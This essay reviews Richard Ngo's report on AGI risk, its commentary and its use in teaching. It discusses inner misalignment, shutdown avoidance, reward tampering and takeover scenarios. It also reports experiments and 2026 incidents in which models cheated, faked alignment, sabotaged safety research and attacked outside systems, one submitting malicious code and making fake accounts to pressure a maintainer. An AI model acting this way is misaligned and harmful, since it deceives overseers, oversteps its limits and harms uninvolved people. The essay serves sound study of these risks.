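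William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, objected to all talk of "our" goals. He argued that a world ruled by a devoted altruist would look very different from one ruled by Mao, and that both would differ from today's world, where competition between states and cultures decides much of what happens. He concluded that "human goals" refers to nothing. In the comments on Ngo's draft, Ngo replied that misalignment is easier to define than alignment. At a minimum, he said, an AI is misaligned if the vast majority of people wouldn't want its goals fulfilled. He admitted that existing governments might fail this test too. Jaan Tallinn thought that people exaggerate their differences, and that almost everyone would object to an AI removing the atmosphere.

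MacAskill also objected on moral grounds. He found it terrifying to imagine most past generations using powerful machines to control their future, and doubted that we are much better at morality than they were. He wanted society to be arranged to converge on the right moral views, whoever holds them. Ngo's minimal definition resolves the complaint about meaning but not the moral objection, because an AI that perfectly obeys a dictator is intent-aligned with the dictator.

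### Outer and inner misalignment

Researchers usually divide the ways training can go wrong into two kinds. The first, outer misalignment, occurs when the training objective also rewards behaviour we don't want. Developers would like an AGI to be helpful, cooperative and respectful of consent, but no one can write a formula for these qualities, so developers reward something measurable that usually goes along with them. Some bad behaviour will also score well on that measure, and training will reinforce it.

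Human judges can help by scoring the AI's behaviour, but Ngo sees three difficulties. Having people judge everything a complex AI does in training would cost too much. They may also have to judge an action before its consequences are known, which is hard even for a move in Go. Finally, they can be fooled, as in one experiment where a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

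Even with a perfect objective, an AI could learn goals that differ from it, a problem called inner misalignment. Ngo expects this where some subgoal, such as gathering information or gaining power, reliably leads to reward. Training might then favour AIs that want the subgoal for its own sake. Similarly, evolution "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and our ancestors came to care about love, happiness and status because these helped. People can now pursue those things in new ways, and few donate sperm or eggs as often as they can, even though doing so would spread their genes.

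Ngo's main example is an agent that gets a reward whenever it follows an instruction. It might come to want to obey, or it might want to avoid being shut down and obey because it knows that disobedience would lead to that. An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to tell these two motives apart. Suppose people tell the agent to delete its backup copy, and losing the backup would raise its chance of eventually being shut down by 1 percentage point. If it refuses, people will shut it down with probability p.

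| | Agent that wants to obey | Agent that wants to avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Training, p = 0.9 | Deletes the backup | Deletes the backup |
| Later, p = 0.05 | Deletes the backup | Deletes the backup |
| Later still, p = 0.001 | Deletes the backup | Keeps the backup |

As long as p stays above 0.01, the two agents act alike and earn the same reward, so training reinforces whichever motive the agent has.

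Which motive an AI acquires depends partly on how complicated the intended goal is. Evolution could hardly have built the concept of genetic fitness into our ancestors' motives, but it could much more easily give them a liking for status. Ngo concludes that complex goals suffer a "double penalty" because they are harder to write into an objective, and an AI is less likely to adopt them even when the objective is right. By the time the AI is clever enough to understand what its developers meant, it may have other motives that are hard to remove, and may be clever enough to hide them. This part of the argument seems weaker for today's language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text before reinforcement learning begins, though that doesn't guarantee that later training will make them care about those values.

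Developers could try to fix this by adding training situations in which well-motivated and badly motivated agents would behave differently, but they don't know which bad motives to test for. The most likely ones are useful in almost every task (it is hard to design one where having more information lowers the score), and the most dangerous ones concern large-scale situations that no one can stage. Matthew Graves was more hopeful. He thought developers could give a simulated robot increasingly realistic opportunities to betray them and train it not to do so. He argued that this would fail only if the AI could reliably tell simulation from reality.

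### Ngo's alternative

Ngo argues that dividing misalignment into outer and inner can mislead, because it suggests that there is some safe objective that we would want an AI to maximise. But an AI in the real world might be able to tamper with whatever delivers its reward, and over a long enough period, tampering will nearly always earn it more reward. If tampering incurs a one-off penalty of 1,000 points but raises the reward from 1 point per step to 10, the AI will have more points after 112 steps than if it hadn't tampered.

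Real agents are also far from maximising anything. They receive rewards in only a tiny fraction of the situations they could face, so their behaviour elsewhere depends on how they generalise. Researchers already alter reward functions for convenience, for instance by adding a bonus for exploring, though they don't see exploration as an end in itself.

Ngo prefers to see the training objective as the most powerful of several tools for shaping how an AI thinks and what it wants. The others include the network's design, the training environments and the learning algorithm. He thinks developers should ask what kind of agent the whole setup tends to produce, and worry less about what would happen if an agent maximised the objective perfectly. They might find a setup that produces very capable AIs with little agency, and so avoid the problem of giving an agent the right goals.

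Christiano thought Ngo had dismissed one kind of safe objective too quickly. A "myopic" agent cares only about the score for its current action, so it has no reason to tamper with later scores. Ngo had said we don't really want such agents, because we want AIs that care about the results of their actions. Christiano replied that the score can be based on long-term results. For example, an evaluator could judge a proposed investment by its likely effects over twenty years and give the score today. He agreed that no fixed reward function would ensure good behaviour, but denied that this rules out a safe objective. He called this kind of objective the main viable approach to building aligned AI.

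Ngo answered that if an AGI learns mostly in simulated worlds and then learns real tasks with little further training, the evaluator will never score most of what matters. Christiano agreed that relying on generalisation alone would be bad, and hoped that developers would also train on real situations and penalise rare catastrophic failures. So they disagree partly about how AGI will be trained. Christiano's approach also needs an evaluator that can foresee an action's effects, which becomes harder as AIs propose actions that people don't understand.

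### Experiments on learned misalignment

Ngo had few experiments to draw on in 2020. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether an AI that learns to cheat in training becomes misaligned in other ways. They taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also pretended to be aligned in 50% of responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12% of attempts on another, although no one had trained it to do either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, took this work as its starting point.

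When the team's training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This is good evidence for Ngo's view of training, because the model was still rewarded for cheating but learned something different from those rewards when the context changed. The experiment shows less about how often such misbehaviour arises by accident, since the team deliberately gave the model the knowledge and opportunity to cheat.

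After the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulated versions of the incidents, the trained model attacked outside systems to get a better score, even after describing those systems as real. It had never done so before this training. The trained model seemed aligned when nothing was obviously scoring it, and Anthropic found no sign of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the task.

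This is the closest match so far to Ngo's AI that understands but doesn't care. But its goal was small and gave it no obvious reason to seek control of the future.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Something similar happened with a model that Anthropic had not deliberately taught to cheat. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though the attempt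 caused no real-world harm.

The model had called the maintainer a simulated "persona", so perhaps it had made a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

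With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models they tested also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

This fits "understands but does not care" only in part. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when someone asked, but it often attacked without considering harm. At other times it argued, badly, that the maintainer wasn't real. For example, it took a file of instructions for Claude as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They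 call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. An agent wholly indifferent to harming people would have little reason to make excuses, so perhaps Mythos 5 had some aversion to harm, but too little to stop it in the middle of a long task.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though GPT-6 Astra usually said the results it was seeing were fabricated. The other six did so in 8% or fewer. Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was an alignment test, so they may have become better behaved or better at noticing tests. This is the problem of Ngo's two agents in practice, and it makes Graves's hope of training betrayal away in simulation look less secure.

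### Could misaligned AIs take control?

An AI with bad goals would still need the power to act on them. *AGI safety from first principles* compares AGIs to a modern human dropped into the Stone Age. This person would know far more than anyone else alive, but Ngo very much doubts that they could take over the world. They could only be in one place at a time, could not travel or send messages quickly, might die in an accident, and would have no infrastructure to use. AGIs, by contrast, would be software that could copy itself, and they would arrive in a world full of computers and networks.

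Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed even about the human case. He pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires with tiny forces by inserting themselves into existing power structures. He would give the most suitable person alive today about a 10% chance of conquering the world if sent back to the 1800s. Max Daniel put the chance lower because others would start to coordinate against a conqueror. Ngo also gives weight to such resistance, since people in power usually act when they see their position eroding.

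Ngo finds two kinds of disaster scenario most compelling. In the first, described by Paul Christiano, people hand AGIs control of more and more companies and institutions because AGIs do the work better. The AGIs gain influence within the existing economy without any single one seizing power. Eventually people could not recover if many of the AIs failed at once, and from then on the AIs have no incentive to obey human laws. Large corporations already gain power while pursuing goals that many people dislike, but they employ humans, which puts some limit on how far they stray from human values.

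In Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios, a single AGI makes technological breakthroughs, perhaps in nanotechnology or biotechnology, that put it far enough ahead to take control. This requires AI to advance too quickly for anyone else to catch up.

AIs could cause either outcome without hating people or even having vast ambitions. Kokotajlo noted that Europeans did not value cheap cotton much, but they had power over the people who produced it and cared so little about them that a small saving was enough reason to mistreat them. He compared this to factory farming, which exists because shoppers would rather pay $4 than $7 for a pound of beef. Ngo agreed and planned to revise his draft to allow for this. If Kokotajlo is right, once AIs have enough power, the fourth premise depends less on the scale of their goals than the second premise suggests.

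Ngo would aim to align the first AIs that are much better than humans at safety research, and make sure their findings are used in building their successors. He doesn't think people must learn to align arbitrarily intelligent AIs before anyone builds them. He names the speed of AI progress and three other factors that affect whether people can stay in control for long enough to carry out this plan.

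Transparency would make AIs easier to control, because people who could see that an AI was planning treachery could shut it down before it acted. Researchers can build tools to interpret a trained network, reward AIs for explaining themselves, or choose designs that are easier to understand, though Ngo expected such designs to perform worse than opaque ones. He noted that neural networks are in one way easier to study than brains, because researchers can read and change every weight. Clumsy attempts at deception by weaker AIs might also warn people, unless every AI that thinks of treachery also realises that it is too weak to succeed and so does not try.

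In 2026 researchers rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Järviniemi and colleagues say that this reasoning was crucial to understanding the incident at all, but that it is unclear how to verify it. Interpretability tools cannot yet reliably identify a model's goals. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in its own incidents. The model it trained to cheat also looked normal on most standard behavioural tests.

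**Constrained deployment.** Developers could run an AGI on secure hardware and let it take only approved actions, such as answering questions. Ngo thought this much safer but unlikely in a competitive market, and expected almost everyone to have an AGI assistant on their phone. He was broadly right about the direction, since more than a billion people now use AI and many systems act on the internet as well as answer questions. Adam Gleave raised the possibility that companies would publish their models for anyone to run. Ngo replied that this might not matter if the published models were two years behind the leading ones. The best models anyone can download are now only months behind.

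**Coordination.** Countries have not coordinated well enough to stop global warming, which is well documented and gets worse gradually. Ngo expected coordinating on AGI to be harder because the danger is more speculative, and thought companies would have strong short-term economic incentives to ignore it. Ben Garfinkel doubted that these incentives would outweigh caution. Governments had been wary of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and a single death caused by an Uber test car seemed to have slowed the industry, while ordinary crashes killed about 30,000 Americans a year. The US Air Force had been slow to adopt even drones, which were obviously useful.

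Ngo thought that coordination would become easier if weaker AIs misbehaved in ways that would clearly be catastrophic in stronger ones. The incidents of 2026 come close to this, and the response so far gives his view some support. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

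Some laws go further, at least in being compulsory. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Garfinkel's example of the Uber crash suggests that governments could become much stricter after a death. But countries do not compete for military advantage with cars, as they might with AGI. One forum reader thought Ngo was too optimistic in framing the conflict as "us" against the AIs, because people would use AGIs against one another and remove safeguards for fear that their enemies would do it first.

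## How was the report received and used in teaching?

Ngo first circulated his report as a Google document, and its readers left long discussions in the margins. The commenters included safety researchers such as Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, as well as William MacAskill and Jaan Tallinn. The threads Ngo later published include a few about passages he had cut.

The threads read like a working discussion, and people sometimes concede points. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, wanted to use Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, to test how hard it is to take over the world. One champion would play anonymously against six amateurs. If skill gave no advantage, the champion would win one game in seven. If champions won 80% of the time, Kokotajlo would conclude that taking over is easy for someone with a large advantage in skill. Ngo answered that this would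 be almost no evidence about the real world. He then partly retracted this, because researchers had learned a lot about cooperation from very simple computer tournaments. But he still thought the win rate would depend mostly on the rules of the game. The better player nearly always wins at chess, and changing how the pieces move in Diplomacy could raise or lower the champion's win rate.

### MacAskill's two claims

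MacAskill's biggest worry was that Ngo had spent a lot of effort defending something few people dispute. MacAskill separated a modest claim from an ambitious one. The modest claim is that, if technology keeps advancing, history will eventually be mainly about what AI systems do, and the results will probably not be what Ngo's readers want. MacAskill thought this was fairly uncontroversial and reason enough for far more people to think about AI.

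The ambitious claim is that the change will also come in our lifetime and be fast, and that people today can influence it with very long-lasting effects. The classic version also includes the claims that a single AI will end up with more power than everyone else combined, and that the right response is to give AIs the same goals as their designers. MacAskill found all these additions highly controversial. Someone choosing between work on AI and work on another cause needs to know whether they are true, but Ngo had written about them only in passing.

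Ngo agreed that he was defending the modest claim, but he didn't agree that most people accept it. Some people don't think of an AI's goals as separate from those of its users. Others expect humans to keep enough power to remain the main actors, or expect it to be easy to give AIs the right goals. Still others think the outcome would be acceptable even if nobody had chosen it, as with the differences between our society and that of our great-great-grandparents.

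On the suggested additions, Ngo left timing to Open Philanthropy and thought little in his argument depended on whether takeoff lasted a month or ten years. He agreed that he should say more about influence, and would argue that people can change the goals of the first AGIs and that doing so would matter for a long time.

MacAskill conceded that the modest claim was important and underappreciated, but he questioned how much influence people could have. He argued that if one AI quickly becomes dominant, its initial goals matter enormously, but if many generations of AIs gradually take over the economy, the effects of an early change are much harder to predict. A forum reader replied that the fast case isn't clearly easier to influence, because people would have to predict when and where it would happen and finish the safety work in time. In the slow case, the reader argued, a few researchers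 might persuade the field to choose the safer of two equally useful ways of building AI.

I think MacAskill's question about influence was the best criticism of the draft as a whole.

Ngo's plan to start by aligning AIs that can do safety research partly answers it, because early choices could then carry over from one generation to the next. This still depends on developers using what those AIs find.

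### Reception on the forums

The moderators of LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many posts with the Alignment Forum, featured both the report and the published comments. They described the report in one notice as one of the best plain-language introductions to AI safety, and in the other as the best short introduction to AI risk then available. A commenter reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky liked Ngo's recent posts and would be willing to pay for more like them.

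Shah summarised the report for his *Alignment Newsletter*. He considered it a good updated case for AI risk, focused on systems created by training. He would have made somewhat different points, but thought Ngo's were enough to show that humanity has work to do. Ngo corrected the summary's statement that he did not rely on other people's arguments. He said that many of the arguments were not new, and that by "first principles" he meant that he took no earlier claim for granted.

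Ngo originally called the report "AI safety from first principles". He changed "AI" to "AGI" after a reader cited the researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that "AI safety" should cover every safety problem with AI, including self-driving car crashes. The reader still wanted the title to mention extinction, but Ngo thought the word would put people off. He also expected AGI to be such a large event that people would take "safety" to mean humanity's survival, and asked who was talking about medium-sized risks from AGI. Someone replied that they had, in a chapter on AIs that could kill ten million people or more without taking over the world.

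A year later, LessWrong users reviewed the best posts of 2020, and one reviewer asked whom the report was for. It seemed to the reviewer more complete than a comparable piece by the researcher Alex Flint, and more academic than the popular introductions by the bloggers Scott Alexander and Tim Urban. The reviewer guessed that Ngo was writing for somewhat sceptical researchers, and wondered how well he had succeeded with them. We can't tell from the praise on the forums, because much of it came from people who were already convinced. One of them wrote that it was the explanation they would have written themselves, given enough time.

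Another forum user wrote a commentary on the report, quotation by quotation. The commenter agreed with much of it, including Ngo's ranking of the four premises, but worried about his hope for less agentic AIs. Someone could connect a mediocre trading program to a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and the program could then query the system for ways to maximise its profits. Together they would form a very capable agent, though neither was one alone. The commenter also suspected that an AI that wanted to stay subordinate to humans might seek influence to make sure that it always could.

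The trading example is a good objection to relying on passive AIs for safety. Ngo argued that agency has to be selected for in training, but in this example someone adds it afterwards.

### The approaching aliens

At the end of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo distinguishes how likely his argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it. He borrows an analogy from Stuart Russell. Suppose a message from space announced that aliens would land on Earth some time in the next century. People might doubt that the message was real, or that the aliens were hostile, but they should still put a lot of effort into making the landing go well.

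Ngo warns against arguing that AI safety would be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%. Most safety researchers think the chance is far higher. If it were that low, he says, the field's arguments would probably contain basic confusions, which people would need to clear up before they could do useful work on making AI safer.

Kokotajlo found the analogy so compelling that he was puzzled by how calm everyone was. He expected the world would panic if most astronomers thought they could see aliens heading our way. Shah replied that anyone can explain the danger from aliens in about two sentences, but nobody could yet do that for AI. He also said that most people did not expect AGI soon, and that people could design AGI to be safe but have no say in what aliens are like. Tallinn thought people's strong instincts about other tribes would apply to aliens, but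 that most people put AI in the same class as "big rocks".

Ngo later taught a version of the analogy that allows for Shah's point about design. In his course's 2022 curriculum, Ngo asked participants to consider that the outcome of meeting much more advanced aliens would depend mainly on the aliens' goals. AGI would be just as alien and powerful, he argued, but people can try to shape its goals, so techniques for doing this are very important. This argument is better than the original because it gives a reason to work on alignment in particular, not just to worry.

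### AGI Safety Fundamentals

The course grew out of a reading group in Cambridge on technical safety papers. Newcomers often couldn't follow the discussion and didn't return, while the experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas. The usual advice to beginners at the time was to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to a researcher. Dewi Erwan set out to create something better with Ngo, who was then doing his PhD at Cambridge. After trials with a couple of local groups, Erwan opened the course online because of the pandemic, and 230 people applied.

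By late 2021 a single round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators, according to Ngo's *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021). Erwan ran the programme for Effective Altruism Cambridge, and Ngo designed the curriculum. Participants met in groups of four to six for 90 minutes a week over eight weeks, and then did a project. Roughly the first half of the course covered the reasons for concern about AGI, and the second half covered proposed technical solutions.

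Participants read only parts of Ngo's report, and which parts they read changed over time. The earliest selection survives indirectly in the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which another group adapted from the Cambridge syllabus.

| Version of the course | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early syllabus, as adapted | First half of "Superintelligence" | First half of "Goals and agency" (optional) | None |
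| January to March 2022 | Introduction and first half of "Superintelligence" | None | None |
| Later in 2022 | Introduction and all of "Superintelligence" | None | "Control" |

Ngo did not require the report's section on goals, "Goals and agency", for the week about goals in either 2022 version of the course, although this was the premise he was least sure of. Someone who had taken the course in 2021 objected. They had assumed that a superintelligence would necessarily adopt the objective function it was trained with as its goal, and they realised that this didn't follow only after reading the section on the course. They pointed out that all the required readings for that week now took large-scale goals for granted.

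Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question, but he wasn't entirely happy with any existing text on it. He thought at first that his own report came closest, then decided that Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had covered it better in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and assigned part of that instead.

The participant's comment is good evidence that the report changed at least one reader's mind, by making part of the case for risk look less certain. It doesn't show much about how sceptics respond to the report, because people who sign up for a course on AGI safety already have some interest in the subject, and most participants had read a book or a few blog posts about it before applying.

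The course grew quickly. The 2022 course received 450 applications and made 342 offers, at a cost of about £440 per student, according to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that the course's organisers founded in August 2022, ran the next round from February to April 2023, as its *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* announced. Several hundred people therefore took the course while parts of Ngo's report were on the reading list. Others could use the list without enrolling, and in October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) still recommended Ngo's curriculum, including a version for groups that preferred to read during meetings.

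By 2026 BlueDot Impact had trained more than 10,000 people, but that total includes courses on other subjects, so it can't be used to estimate how many have read Ngo's report. It is unclear whether the organisation still assigns the report, but the outline of its alignment course has changed. In autumn 2025 TAISI, a group in Toronto, used a near-copy of the course that begins with language models and then covers alignment, learning from feedback and methods of oversight, whereas Ngo's course began with the idea of AGI. Students who already use capable language models may need less convincing that general AI is possible.

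### How Ngo's views developed

In September 2021 Ngo debated Yudkowsky at length on a chat server set up by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the logs. Ngo spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views, and wrote *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* partly to set out more of his own.

Ngo told Filan in 2022 that he and Yudkowsky agree more than the logs of their conversations suggest. An obedient AI with a difficult task has to work out intermediate steps and find ways to achieve them. People want it to make an exception for them, so that it doesn't treat manipulating its operator as one of those steps. They also want it to generalise boldly about how the world works, but not to turn a small goal into a large one. Ngo accepts Yudkowsky's point that these exceptions become less natural as an AI becomes more capable.

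Ngo doubts that they already break down in AIs that are only somewhat better than humans. Evolution specialised people for spreading into new areas, gathering resources and fighting much more than for mathematics or alignment research, so AIs might overtake people at useful research before they overtake them at seeking power. Yudkowsky had suggested that someone would need to use AI for a drastic act to prevent disaster, such as melting every GPU (the chips that run most AI) on Earth. Ngo hoped that AIs could do much of the safety research, and that governments could slow dangerous development by means fairly similar to those they use to monitor uranium.

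The debate changed Ngo's mind about two things. He realised that his optimism about governments lacked detail, and began work on a research agenda for AI governance. He also came to think that Yudkowsky's views on intelligence, agency and self-improvement rest on a few deep ideas that can't easily be separated. Ngo and Shah had tried hard to find a precise argument behind Yudkowsky's talk of utility functions, and failed. Ngo now thought there wasn't one, and that Yudkowsky was pointing towards a theory that nobody has yet worked out.

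By then Ngo was also moving further from the division between outer and inner misalignment. He imagined a spectrum from an AI guided entirely by its reward function to one that makes no reference to it, and he expected real systems to fall somewhere between. Training would therefore be partly like evolution, which shaped human motives from outside, and partly like the learning that happens within a human brain.

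When asked how much of the problem was alignment, Ngo assigned about 50% of his concern to alignment itself, 25% to alignment-related governance failures, and 25% to misuse or to conflict caused by major technological change. These percentages are not probabilities of disaster, but he was giving real weight to dangers he had mostly set aside in 2020.

Ngo also thought the report had not fully filled the gap he wrote it for, because there were still few short, accessible and convincing explanations of the risks for people who know machine learning. He said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does not engage with machine learning and that Russell's *Human Compatible* spends little time on why to expect the risks.

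Ngo's next attempt was a paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). He added it to the course that year. It followed readings on badly chosen rewards, AIs that learn the wrong goals, and instrumental convergence, and explored how such problems might arise in deep learning. In a comment reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), Ngo, by then on OpenAI's governance team, agreed that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers. He said he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk, and that his own was under review at a leading machine learning conference.

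Ngo did not think a formal model would help much. He wanted to establish misaligned, power-seeking AGI as "a credible scientific hypothesis", and he expected most people who found it credible to agree that investigating it should be a priority. This aim is more modest than making the strongest possible case for an existential threat, and closer to his use of Russell's alien analogy.
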